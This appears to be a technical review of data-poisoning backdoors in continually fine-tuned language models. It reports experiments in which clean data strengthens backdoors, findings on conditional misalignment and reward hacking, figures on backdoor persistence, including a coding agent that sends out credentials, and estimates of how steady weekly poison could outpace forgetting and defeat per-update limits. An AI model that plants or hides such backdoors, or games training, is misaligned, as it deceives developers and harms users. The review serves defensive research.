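Ten similar examples produce one training step if they share a batch but ten steps if they are spread over ten batches, with each gradient computed from the newly updated weights. Because common optimisers rescale their steps, a gradient ten times as large does not move the weights ten times as far. Batches with more poisoned examples did reach a given success rate in slightly fewer steps, so the number of steps is not the only factor. Souly and colleagues expect this effect to matter little in realistic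 attacks, where a batch would rarely contain many poisoned examples.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

These mechanisms could explain why clean data fails to remove a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues found cases in which the backdoor formed only with clean data present. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model's output that has no visible connection to the trait. The effect depends on both models starting from the same weights. The team told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for users who gave a particular first name. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the poisoned examples contained no German. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists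 for other users without the German instruction. The team then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on these lists and asked them everyday questions.

A copy trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the question included the trigger name and never otherwise. In a similar experiment with the smaller Gemma-3-4b-it, the rate rose from 0% to 98.7%.

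More data also means more training steps, so the team tested whether the extra steps caused the German answers. They trained Qwen on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for 8,210 steps, as many as for the largest mixture, and it never answered in German. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time. The team ran the step control only for the largest mixture, so it is weaker evidence about the smaller ones.

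After training for a single pass over 50,000 poisoned lists and a million clean ones, three models answered the trigger name in German 84% of the time. A model can therefore learn this response without training on any poisoned example twice. This matters for continual fine-tuning, where a model may train on each conversation only once.

Two other experiments involved no subliminal learning. In one, the poisoned examples were a particular user's requests for the name of a bird, answered with now-obsolete names from an American book of 1838. Earlier work had found that such answers could give a model a general 19th-century persona. With 600 poisoned examples, Qwen showed the persona in about 8% of its answers to that user. After the team added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names from the same book that are still in use, the rate rose to 71.9%. The language model that judged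 the answers was rather lenient. A person checked 220 answers it had marked as positive in related runs on Gemma and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. The true rates are therefore probably a good deal lower, but lenient judging alone cannot explain such a large rise.

The other experiment used a small classifier of handwritten digits. The team put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network misclassified 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this rate to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%.

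Every run lasted 1,500 steps, so the network trained on each poisoned digit about 38 times without the clean data and about 8 times with it, yet the backdoor was stronger with the clean data.

The digits from 0 to 4 help explain why. Without clean data, the network classified almost all of them as 7 when they had the patch, but also 83.5% of them when they didn't. It had learned to label these digits 7 largely regardless of the patch, and adding clean images prevented that.

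### A formula for the effect

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a hypothesis for what is going on. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the trigger name always appear together, so the model could link the German trait to either. Let b_task be the part of the trait that it links to the task and b_trig the part that it links to the name, and set the whole trait to 1. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, and leaving out random noise, training minimises

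n_p (1 − b_task − b_trig)² + q n_c b_task² + a b_task² + c b_trig²

The first term comes from the poisoned examples, where the two parts should add up to 1. The second comes from the clean examples, where the task appears without the trait, so b_task should be 0. q measures how well the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The last two terms penalize moving away from the original model. The penalty a is much smaller than c because the network represents a whole kind of task far more strongly than a single name, so relying on the task requires a smaller change.

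At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to b_task and b_trig are both zero, which gives

n_p (1 − b_task − b_trig) = (a + q n_c) b_task = c b_trig

Call this common value F. The part of the trait that the model fails to fit is F/n_p, the task's part is F/(a + q n_c), and the trigger's part is F/c. The three must add up to 1. Solving for the trigger's part, L, gives

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

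An everyday question contains the name but no number task, so L is the only part of the trait that can show up in the answer. The table assumes a perfect match (q = 1) and uses a = 50 and c = 1,500, values the team chose for illustration.

| Clean examples | L with 100 poisoned examples | L with 5,000 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
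| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.76 |

With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the model associates about 96% of the trait with the task and 3% with the name, so it shows the trait only where nobody would notice. Adding 100,000 clean examples makes the task a very poor explanation for the trait, and the model then associates the trait mostly with the name. With 100 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data produces this shift, because so little evidence cannot overcome the penalty on the name.

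As clean data grows, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples but not on their share. This may partly explain the near-constant numbers in other experiments. For instance, the clean pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo closely matched the poisoned ones. Once there are enough such pairs, adding more barely changes L under this formula.

Measurements inside two students fit the hypothesis. Clarke and colleagues measured how far each student's internal activity, just before it answered, had shifted from the original model's in the direction that an instruction to speak German produces. In the student trained only on poisoned lists, the shift was 100 units with the trigger name and 51 with other names, and the student still answered in English. In the student trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 units with the trigger name, and with other names the activity changed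 almost at right angles to the German direction.

The formula also fails when there is no clean data. It predicts an L near zero for any number of poisoned examples, but Gemma began to learn the German switch from about 50,000 poisoned lists and learned it perfectly from 200,000. The formula also leaves out batch size, which affected the results. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, Qwen learned nothing at batch sizes of 16, 32 or 64, but learned something in most runs at 256.

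This result fits poorly with the hypothesis about successive steps. By a rough calculation, 4,800 steps at batch size 16 included a poisoned list, compared with 2,800 at batch size 256, yet the model learned the backdoor only with the larger batches. Perhaps the poisoned steps have to come close together, and at batch size 16 only one step in 13 was poisoned. But Souly and colleagues found little difference between poisoning a batch at every step and at every fifth step.

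### Conditions that nobody planted

The same mechanism can work without an attacker. Developers sometimes have training data with a known flaw, such as answers that game a grading rule instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, trains on the flawed answers, and removes the instruction before release. Developers hope the model will link the behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it. Anthropic found that instructions work better if they already bring out the behaviour strongly before this training. It also notes that the developer must know about the behaviour in advance, and that the method sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

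Tying bad behaviour to an instruction may make that behaviour conditional. Clarke and colleagues tested this on Qwen with 970 examples in every training set. The poisoned examples were reward-hacking answers to low-stakes tasks, under a system prompt that asked for them. The clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary assistant prompt. The team then asked general questions and counted misaligned answers, such as dangerous advice. The training data contained no such answers.

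In this experiment, poisoning had a modest effect, but the trigger was the developer's own safety measure, a special system prompt. When all 970 examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 194 were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%. It was 4.5% under the ordinary prompt, so a routine evaluation would have missed the effect. A system prompt similar to the special one produced a rate of 9.5%.

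Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Mixing in benign data, further training on helpful and harmless answers, and inoculation prompting all reduced the misalignment on ordinary prompts, but it could still appear when prompts contained cues that resembled the training data. After inoculation prompting, these cues were hard to predict. Some prompts triggered an unwanted persona even though they asked for the opposite, and others triggered it even though they shared only a few words with the original instruction.

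Inoculation prompting can still be useful. Dubiński and colleagues cite a report that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, and that the company has begun using it to train Claude. But a developer can't tell from a low rate of misaligned behaviour on ordinary prompts whether the behaviour has gone or has only become conditional.

Clarke and colleagues showed the difference by fine-tuning Qwen on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, with and without a special system prompt as the trigger, and with and without 30,000 general instruction examples. Before this fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time. Each row covers two runs.

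| Trigger on the poisoned examples | Clean examples | Misaligned answers with the trigger | Misaligned answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 19.0–25.0% |
| None | 30,000 | – | 3.4–6.4% |
| Special system prompt | 30,000 | 49.4–54.2% | 3.3–5.4% |

Clean data diluted the poison as expected when there was no trigger, but when there was one, it removed the poison's effect only on ordinary prompts. The trigger prompt openly asked for malicious behaviour, which might have strengthened the effect, but a meaningless tag on 6,000 poisoned examples also gave rates of about 40%. Here the poison was strong enough to work by itself, as in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, and clean data only narrowed the range of prompts it affected.

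### Three kinds of clean data

Different kinds of clean data have quite different effects. For the Marsh chatbot, unrelated clean data might be requests for help with code. Contrastive clean data consists of examples of the same kind as the poisoned ones but without the trigger or the unwanted behaviour, such as questions about other fictional characters answered in English. Clean data can also contain the trigger without the unwanted behaviour, such as questions about Marsh answered in English.

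In the experiments on number lists and bird names, unrelated data neither created the backdoor nor reliably prevented it. Qwen never answered in German when general instructions replaced all the clean lists. Replacing only half of the lists lowered the German rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers to the instructions. In the reward-hacking experiment, the misalignment rate was 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems, compared with 15.7% with closely matching data. The boundary between unrelated and contrastive data is therefore not sharp, which is why the formula has a sliding scale for q.

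Contrastive data strengthened the backdoor in most of these experiments, provided there was enough poison. With 1,500 poisoned lists, Qwen's highest backdoor rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists. With 500 poisoned lists, it was up to 24% with 25,000 clean lists and no more than 2% with 200,000. So clean data can still dilute a small amount of poison. Poisoning about 0.1% of a large dataset, the usual proportion, may or may not be enough to withstand dilution, depending on how many examples that is.

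Contrastive data also makes the condition more precise. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a safety measure. The method takes a small set of answers known to be free of an unwanted trait, pairs them with many different ordinary prompts, and keeps the inoculation prompt for every other training example. In six set-ups, with models of 7 to 70 billion weights, the trait appeared less often under other prompts than it did when every training example had the inoculation prompt. This precision is useful to a developer who knows the condition, but it would make a backdoor harder to find by accident for a developer who doesn't.

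Clean data that contains the trigger directly weakens the backdoor. Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the flawed answers under the inoculation prompt with clean answers to the same requests. Replacing half of the answers removed about half of the unwanted trait under that prompt, and smaller replacements reduced it roughly in proportion.

A small extension of the regression formula gives the same result. Suppose that n_t examples contain both the task and the trigger but not the trait. The average trait over all the examples with the trigger is then n_p/(n_p + n_t) instead of 1, and

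L = [n_p / (n_p + n_t)] / (1 + c/(n_p + n_t) + c/(a + q n_c))

If clean answers replace poisoned ones, n_p + n_t stays the same and L falls linearly as the share of poisoned answers falls. For this kind of clean data, the poisoned share does matter, but as a share of the examples with the trigger, not of all the training data.

A developer can produce such examples for an inoculation prompt because they wrote the prompt. They do not know an attacker's trigger, so they can get such examples for it only by chance. If many ordinary users ask about Marsh and get English answers, their conversations will weaken the backdoor. But if only the attacker mentions the name, another million conversations about other subjects will contain none of the examples needed to weaken it.

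### How far the results reach

Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, and trained LoRA adapters in almost all of these experiments. A rank-1 adapter was enough to learn the German switch. When the team trained all of Gemma's weights instead, all nine runs learned the switch, but six lost it completely between the seventh and sixteenth pass through the data. None of nine comparable adapter runs lost it within twenty passes. The adapter may not be the reason for this difference, because the learning rates also differed. The team did not test full fine-tuning of larger models, or pretraining.

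The choice of optimiser had a larger effect. The main experiments used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. With plain gradient descent, Gemma never answered in German at any of three learning rates. In the bird experiment, plain gradient descent produced the 19th-century persona at similar rates for the trigger name (8.8%) and other prompts (10.1%), so the persona was not tied to the trigger. These runs may have needed more training. If not, the effect depends on adaptive optimisers, which developers of language models normally use.

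## How timing within the stream affects learning and forgetting

When a developer shuffles a dataset and trains on it once, the poisoned examples are scattered fairly evenly through the run. In a stream, the model trains on each week's conversations after the previous week's, and the developer may restart the learning rate schedule for each update or mix in some older data. Poisoned examples that arrive long before a release may be followed by months of clean training, while those in the last update before it are followed by none.

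Two streams that contain the same examples in a different order can produce different models, because the training program computes each gradient from the current weights. The first German answer about Marsh changes the model differently from the fifty-first, and the clean conversations in between also change the weights.

### Poison at the beginning, at the end or throughout

Souly and colleagues tested how the order of training examples affects the backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. They mixed the poisoned examples and their matching refusals evenly into a set of harmless instructions, or put them all at the beginning or end of training.

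Spreading the poisoned examples evenly through the training data worked best. Putting them at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100. Putting them at the beginning mostly failed because training on the harmless instructions that followed gradually removed the backdoor.

With only 20 poisoned examples, the result was reversed. Placing them at the beginning of training left a backdoor that was still detectable at the end, but placing them at the end had no effect, even though no clean data came after them. The harmless instructions must have made the backdoor harder to learn without completely removing one that the model had already learned. Consistent with this, the model needed fewer poisoned examples at the end when they followed about 1,000 examples instead of about 10,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, and suggest only that the clean training somehow moved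 the weights to a place from which the behaviour was harder to learn. On Pythia, by contrast, having four times as much clean text beforehand had made no difference. Twenty examples is also close to the minimum for this backdoor, where results tend to vary between runs, so the finding needs repeating.

These runs used a constant learning rate. When the rate instead fell steadily during training, evenly spread poison was as effective as before, but poison at the end became much less effective because the last steps were small. A developer who restarts the learning rate for every weekly update gives each week's data some large steps. Shuffling the data within each update would make an example's position within that week matter little, but the model would still train on the weeks in order.

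A falling learning rate can also hide how much a model forgets. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion weights, and inserted several thousand extra documents. Most were ordinary scientific papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts, with no poison. They compared the resulting model with one trained on the same data without the insertions. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. Documents inserted late had less time to fade, but the low learning rate made their effect smaller to begin with. These two influences roughly cancelled out, so a document's timing seemed hardly to matter in the final model. A developer who examined only that model would not see how much it had forgotten during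 training.

### Sparse and dense poison

Souly and colleagues found on Pythia that packing many poisoned examples into one batch wastes some of them. In a stream, the attacker may have the opposite problem, with poisoned examples spread too thinly across batches. With 10,000 conversations a week and batches of 32, the Marsh chatbot trains on about 313 batches per update. Ten poisoned conversations would usually land in ten different batches, leaving about 97% of the batches with no poison.

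Experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo suggest that long gaps between poisoned examples need not stop the attack. Souly and colleagues used a batch size of 1 and never repeated an example, so each poisoned example had its own training step. The largest dataset had 90 poisoned examples among 100,000, so they were about 1,100 steps apart on average. The model still switched to German in more than 80% of tests.

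The number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiments were more sensitive to dilution. With 500 poisoned lists, the switch to German faded as the lists became sparser, but with 1,500 it did not. A list of numbers teaches the switch much more weakly than an actual German answer does, so its effect may be more easily lost between one poisoned batch and the next.

Repeating a small set of lists worked no better than a single pass over fresh ones. With almost the same number of steps, ten passes over a tenth of the data gave German rates of 72% and 77% in two sets of runs, compared with 84% for the single pass.

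### How fast clean training wears a backdoor away

Clean fine-tuning can eventually remove a backdoor even if nobody is looking for it. When Souly and colleagues continued to train their poisoned Llama models on harmless instructions, the attack success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 examples, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The Marsh chatbot would need ten weekly updates without new poison to train on that many examples.

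Pythia forgot the backdoor much more slowly. The team took a checkpoint from near the end of pretraining, trained it on five batches of only poisoned text, and then trained it on clean text for the roughly 1,000 steps (about a million passages) left in the original schedule. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The low learning rate at that stage of pretraining probably also slowed the forgetting.

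Older work on memorisation similarly found that models forget quickly at first and then slowly. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) inserted unusual phrases into the training data of a speech-recognition model and later removed them. It measured memory by "exposure", a logarithmic score of how much easier a phrase is to guess than a random one. Exposure dropped from 14.0 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps after the phrases were removed, then only to about 2 over the next 40,000. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), language models' memory of a single special batch fell to a floor that was higher for larger models. Training on the batch repeatedly raised the floor further.

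The method of poisoning also affects how long a backdoor lasts. Souly and colleagues prepared three Pythia models with different mixtures of poisoned and clean batches. All three had attack success rates near 100% before the team trained them on clean text. One model's backdoor declined faster than another's at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three models, the team drew no conclusion about which mixtures produce the longest-lasting backdoors. Because the curves crossed, a single measurement after a week or two of clean data can be a poor guide to how much of a backdoor will remain later.

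Training directly against the backdoor behaviour weakens it far faster than training on unrelated clean data. The team took two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. Using 50 to 100 of these examples reduced the attack success rate substantially but not to zero, and with 100 it fell below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples removed almost all of the backdoor behaviour. This method requires knowing the behaviour but not the trigger. A company with German customers could not use it, because its chatbot would start answering them in English.

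Some backdoors show little sign of fading. In *Thought-Transfer*, researchers trained a 14-billion-weight reasoning model for three passes on poisoned data, then for three more on an equal amount of clean data, and the attack remained effective. That is a modest amount of clean training compared with 100,000 examples, so the result doesn't rule out slow decay.

### Backdoors implanted before release

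The best-known early study of persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned Claude models to have backdoors. One backdoor made the model write insecure code, and another made it produce a hostile phrase. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning weakened them most, particularly in smaller models. Training against adversarial prompts sometimes seemed to teach the models to recognise the trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

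In a December 2025 study, Cui and colleagues tracked backdoors through two rounds of clean fine-tuning. They implanted a backdoor in a sentiment-classification task, then fine-tuned the model on clean sentiment data, as a cautious user might, and afterwards on programming and mathematics problems mixed with some of the clean sentiment data. The table gives attack success rates for a Llama model with 1 billion weights.

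| How the attacker chose the trigger | At release | After clean sentiment data | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rare words | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Optimised to work at release | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Optimised to survive later training | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two Qwen models gave broadly similar results, and the backdoor in the last row kept at least 99% of its success in all three models. So ordinary backdoors tend to fade, but an attacker who prepares for later training can largely prevent this. All three models were small, with at most 1.5 billion weights.

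Developers often replay some old data during an update so that the model doesn't forget earlier skills. This may also help preserve a backdoor. When Cui and colleagues replayed clean sentiment data in the second round, the persistent backdoor's success rate was 100% and accuracy on the sentiment task was 88%. Without replay, the success rate fell to 67% and accuracy to 81%. The replayed examples were all clean, so the backdoor seems to have survived because the task it was attached to survived. The effect could be worse in a poisoned stream, since a developer who replays old conversations may also replay some of the poisoned ones.

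A later study found that supervised fine-tuning removed much more of a backdoor than reinforcement learning did. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a backdoor that made them send a file of credentials to an attacker, then trained them on clean tasks. After 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, the attack success rate had dropped from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks then barely changed these rates, leaving them at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test, with the trigger placed earlier in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 test prompts, the increase could be due to chance.

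Zhan and colleagues also compared versions of the 7-billion-weight model that differed in how firmly the backdoor was established before the clean training. They measured this by the loss on examples with the trigger and the malicious response, where a lower loss means a firmer backdoor. The weakest backdoors kept an attack success rate of 23% after clean fine-tuning, and the strongest kept up to 95%. Because the loss can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%, extra poisoned examples may make a backdoor last longer even when they don't raise the success rate. Llama's backdoors, however, faded regardless of the number of poisoned examples.

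An important limit of all three studies is that the attacker had full control over the fine-tuning that implanted the backdoor but could not add poison once the later training began. An attacker in a continual fine-tuning stream has much less control over the model but can send more poison every week. The threat then depends on both how long a backdoor lasts after the poison stops and whether new poison arrives faster than the model forgets the old.

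### A simple model of accumulation

Suppose that each update adds the effect of k poisoned examples, and that a fraction r of the effect already present survives the update. If E_t is the total after t updates, counted in "effective" examples, then

E_t = r · E_{t−1} + k

Starting from zero, this adds up to

E_t = k · (1 + r + r² + … + r^(t−1)) = k · (1 − r^t) / (1 − r)

As the updates continue, r^t shrinks towards zero and the total approaches k/(1 − r). With k = 10 and r = 0.95, the limit is 200. At that level, the model forgets 5% of the total each week, or ten examples, which is as many as the attacker adds.

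These values are illustrative, and nobody has fitted the model to data. The table shows how strongly the results depend on r when ten poisoned conversations arrive each week. The last two columns use 50 and 90 examples, the range in which GPT-3.5-turbo's German switch passed 80%.

| Share surviving each update (r) | Limit of the total | Weeks to reach 50 | Weeks to reach 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | never | never |
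| 0.8 | 50 | never | never |
| 0.9 | 100 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | none | 5 | 9 |

This attacker never succeeds if the model forgets a fifth or more of the effect each week, but succeeds within months if it forgets a tenth or less. The attacker could produce the data-stealing agent in *SilentCall*, which needed at least 750 poisoned examples, at r = 0.99 but not at 0.95. A backdoor also takes a while to fade once it has built up. Starting from 200 with r = 0.95, the total would not drop below 50 until 28 weeks after the last poisoned conversation.

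Two studies give some support for treating k as constant. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that each repeated exposure to a new fact helped a 7-billion-weight model by a roughly constant amount, though the first exposure helped most. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers up to 32 times, and the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. But the strange result with 20 examples implies that the value of a poisoned example can depend on the clean training before it, in which case k changes during the stream.

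The retention rate r is harder to estimate, and the results of the Llama experiments conflict. An attack success rate near zero after 100,000 clean examples would fit a backdoor that keeps a twentieth of its effect. If those examples were spread over ten weekly updates, r would be about 0.74, and the accumulated effect of ten poisoned examples a week would never exceed that of 39 new ones. With the same r, poison spread evenly through 100,000 examples should lose almost two-thirds of its effect by the end, so the attacker should need nearly three times as many poisoned examples as in a small dataset. Souly and colleagues found that they needed hardly any more. Perhaps each new poisoned example restores some of the effect of earlier ones, so that a backdoor fades more slowly when it is regularly reinforced. If so, estimates based on decay after the poisoning stops would understate how much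 the effect accumulates while it continues.

A fixed r also fails when later training changes the form in which a backdoor appears. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on poisoned pretraining, the backdoor barely showed until clean fine-tuning taught the model the chat format it would use as an agent. This clean training made the backdoor much stronger as measured by behaviour alone. In the largest model, the backdoor's success rate then hardly changed in the later stages.

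Later data may contain other conditional behaviours too. In 115 experiments, Huang, Puri and colleagues (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, 2026) installed a second backdoor, with a different trigger and response, on top of an existing one. The second erased the first about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the first survived in whole or in part, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's response. A single number for the surviving effect can't capture that last outcome. When a model had learned several backdoors together, later ones erased only about 36% of them.

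### Limits on a single update

Even so, the accumulation model is useful for thinking about safety limits. A developer might decide that an update is acceptable if it contains no more than a certain number of suspicious examples. To keep the total below a threshold T, the limit on each update has to satisfy

k < (1 − r) · T

With a threshold of 50 and r = 0.95, this allows 2.5 poisoned examples a week, or one in 4,000 conversations. With r = 0.99, it allows one every two weeks. If the model forgets nothing, no weekly limit above zero stays safe indefinitely. A test of whether ten poisoned examples can create a backdoor in one update would be negative, but it would provide very little evidence about the effect of a year of such updates.

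The limit must also account for how often the developer updates the model. If the developer moves from weekly to daily updates and keeps the limit of ten examples per update, an attacker can add 70 a week. Assuming the same 5% loss each week, the total would approach about 1,370 instead of 200.

Limiting how far each update can move the weights has a similar weakness. If each update can move them by at most a distance δ, T updates can still move them by up to Tδ if they all point in the same direction. Poisoned examples that all teach the same link might well push the weights in a consistent direction.

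Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove a related result. They study methods that train on each new batch of data with a penalty for moving away from the previous weights:

w_t = the w that minimises L_t(w) + ½ ‖w − w_{t−1}‖²

L_t is the average loss on the new data, and the developer can choose how heavily the penalty weighs on different directions. If an attacker poisons a constant share of the updates in a way that shifts the data, in some cases no penalty can guarantee that the model converges to the right answer, even when the amount of poison in each update is limited. A persistent shift caused by an attacker can look the same as a real change in the data, so a penalty strong enough to block one also blocks the other. The theorem is about a model's overall error and doesn't deal with backdoors. Hu and Duan offer a guarantee for attacks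 on only a fixed number of updates, using a check that compares consecutive weight changes, but it would not cover an attacker who contributes every week.

Measuring each new version against the vetted checkpoint prevents the allowance from renewing with each update, because the changes from all earlier updates count towards the same limit. Useful learning also counts towards it, so the developer will eventually have to raise the limit or approve a newer checkpoint as the reference, and that checkpoint may already contain the backdoor.

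## How user and agent interactions become training examples

Each of the ten weekly conversations about Elena Marsh included a finished German answer, which kept the arithmetic simple. But in most systems that learn from their users, the model writes the answers and the users only react to them. A dishonest user's influence therefore depends on how the developer turns those reactions into weight updates.

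### From a keystroke to a new checkpoint

Cursor, a company known for its AI code editor, has described its own process in some detail. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. The model was handling over 400 million requests a day when Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how they trained it on those decisions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

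0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it suggests nothing when p is below 25%. To raise the average reward J, the training program follows the policy gradient:

∇J = average of R · ∇ log P(a | s; θ)

Here, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, and R is the reward it earned. The formula works only for actions chosen by the current version of the model. Cursor therefore had to release each new version to its users before it could collect data for the next training step, and each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The finished model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

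In 2026 the company extended this approach to Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. The editor records how users respond to Composer's work. In each cycle, the team collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. The team then runs the new version through several evaluation suites, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse. If it passes, the team releases it to people who use Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

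The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release more than 30 versions a week. An attacker who sent ten bad conversations a week would reach fewer than a third of these versions, and any effect would have to build up over many of them.

A/B tests of Composer 1.5 showed modest improvements. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

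Interactions can also reach a model by a slower route. In July 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* announced a model trained jointly with the AI developer SpaceXAI. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor that captured how people and agents work with code and software tools. It also accidentally included a copy of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor could not say how large the advantage was, which shows how hard it can be to measure the effect of known data, let alone that of hidden poison.

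SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), and by the end of November the product had become Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026). The Grok 4.5 announcement says that Composer 2.5 will remain available but does not mention the five-hour cycle, so it is unclear whether live training continues.

### Learning from replies and tool results

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a similar loop for OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own devices. The agent's model runs on a central server, which receives each conversation and trains the model on it while the model continues to answer requests.

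The system uses a separate judge model to score each response +1, −1 or 0, based on the response and the user's reply or tool output that followed it. The judge scores each response several times, and the majority score becomes the reward. The judge should treat a repeated question from the user as a sign of dissatisfaction. A passing software test suggests success, and an error message suggests failure.

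A reply can also say what the agent should have done, such as checking a file first. The judge model then condenses the reply into a short hint. The system adds this hint to the original prompt and calculates how the model's probabilities for each token would have changed. Training moves the model some way towards those probabilities, so that next time it behaves more as if it had already received the hint. For a possible token v, the size of the push is

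w_v · clip[ log P(v | prompt and hint) − log P(v | prompt), −C, C ]

The weight w_v is larger for tokens the model was already likely to choose. The clip function limits each difference to between −C and C. With C = 1, the value used in the personal-agent experiments, a hint counts as making a token at most about 2.7 times more or less likely. Wang and colleagues added the limit to keep training stable, but it might also weaken the effect of a malicious correction.

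The researchers tested the system with simulated users, played by another language model, who brought it school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework without bold text or numbered lists, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None stated their preference in the opening message. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B after every 16 samples and counted a preference as learned once the model's first response satisfied it in three consecutive sessions.

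When the three users shared one model trained on both rewards and hints, it took an average of 10.3 sessions to learn their preferences. Training on rewards alone took 14.1 sessions and on hints alone 29.7, probably because few replies contain a useful correction. Separate models for each user, trained on both signals, took 15.0 sessions.

Sharing a model made learning faster, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model learned to use each style only for its own task. A plain, long and friendly answer would please all three users. If the model learned to write that way for everyone, each user's taste changed the answers the others received. The simulated users were also perfectly consistent about what they wanted, unlike most real people.

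### What a participant can control

The routes give participants quite different amounts of control.

| Route | What a participant supplies | Who writes the response used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A complete response | The participant |
| Ratings of a chatbot | A prompt and a rating | The model |
| Cursor Tab | Code, and a decision to accept or reject | The model |
| Composer | Requests, follow-up messages, and decisions to keep or remove edits | The model |
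| OpenClaw-RL | Requests, replies, corrections and tool results | The model, with a push towards any hint in the reply |
| Stored interactions | Messages and code | The participant, the model or both |

The Marsh attacker needs the first or last route. On the other routes, someone who wants German answers has to get the model to produce them and then get the system to record approval. A correction gives more control than a rating because its wording influences which tokens become more likely, but the judge model's output still determines whether the correction counts as meaningful and how it is condensed.

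An attacker does not have to be a user. An agent may run code from a public repository, and whoever wrote that code can influence the test results and error messages. If the training system turns those results into rewards, an outsider has some influence over the weights, though little control over what the agent wrote before running the code.

Agents can also carry malicious content forward in their saved memories and skills. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) surveys these alongside changes to model weights.

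### Poisoning a model through ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an ordinary user to find out how much one could do with only prompts and ratings, such as a thumbs-up. The MIT team first released the study in July 2025 and has since revised it.

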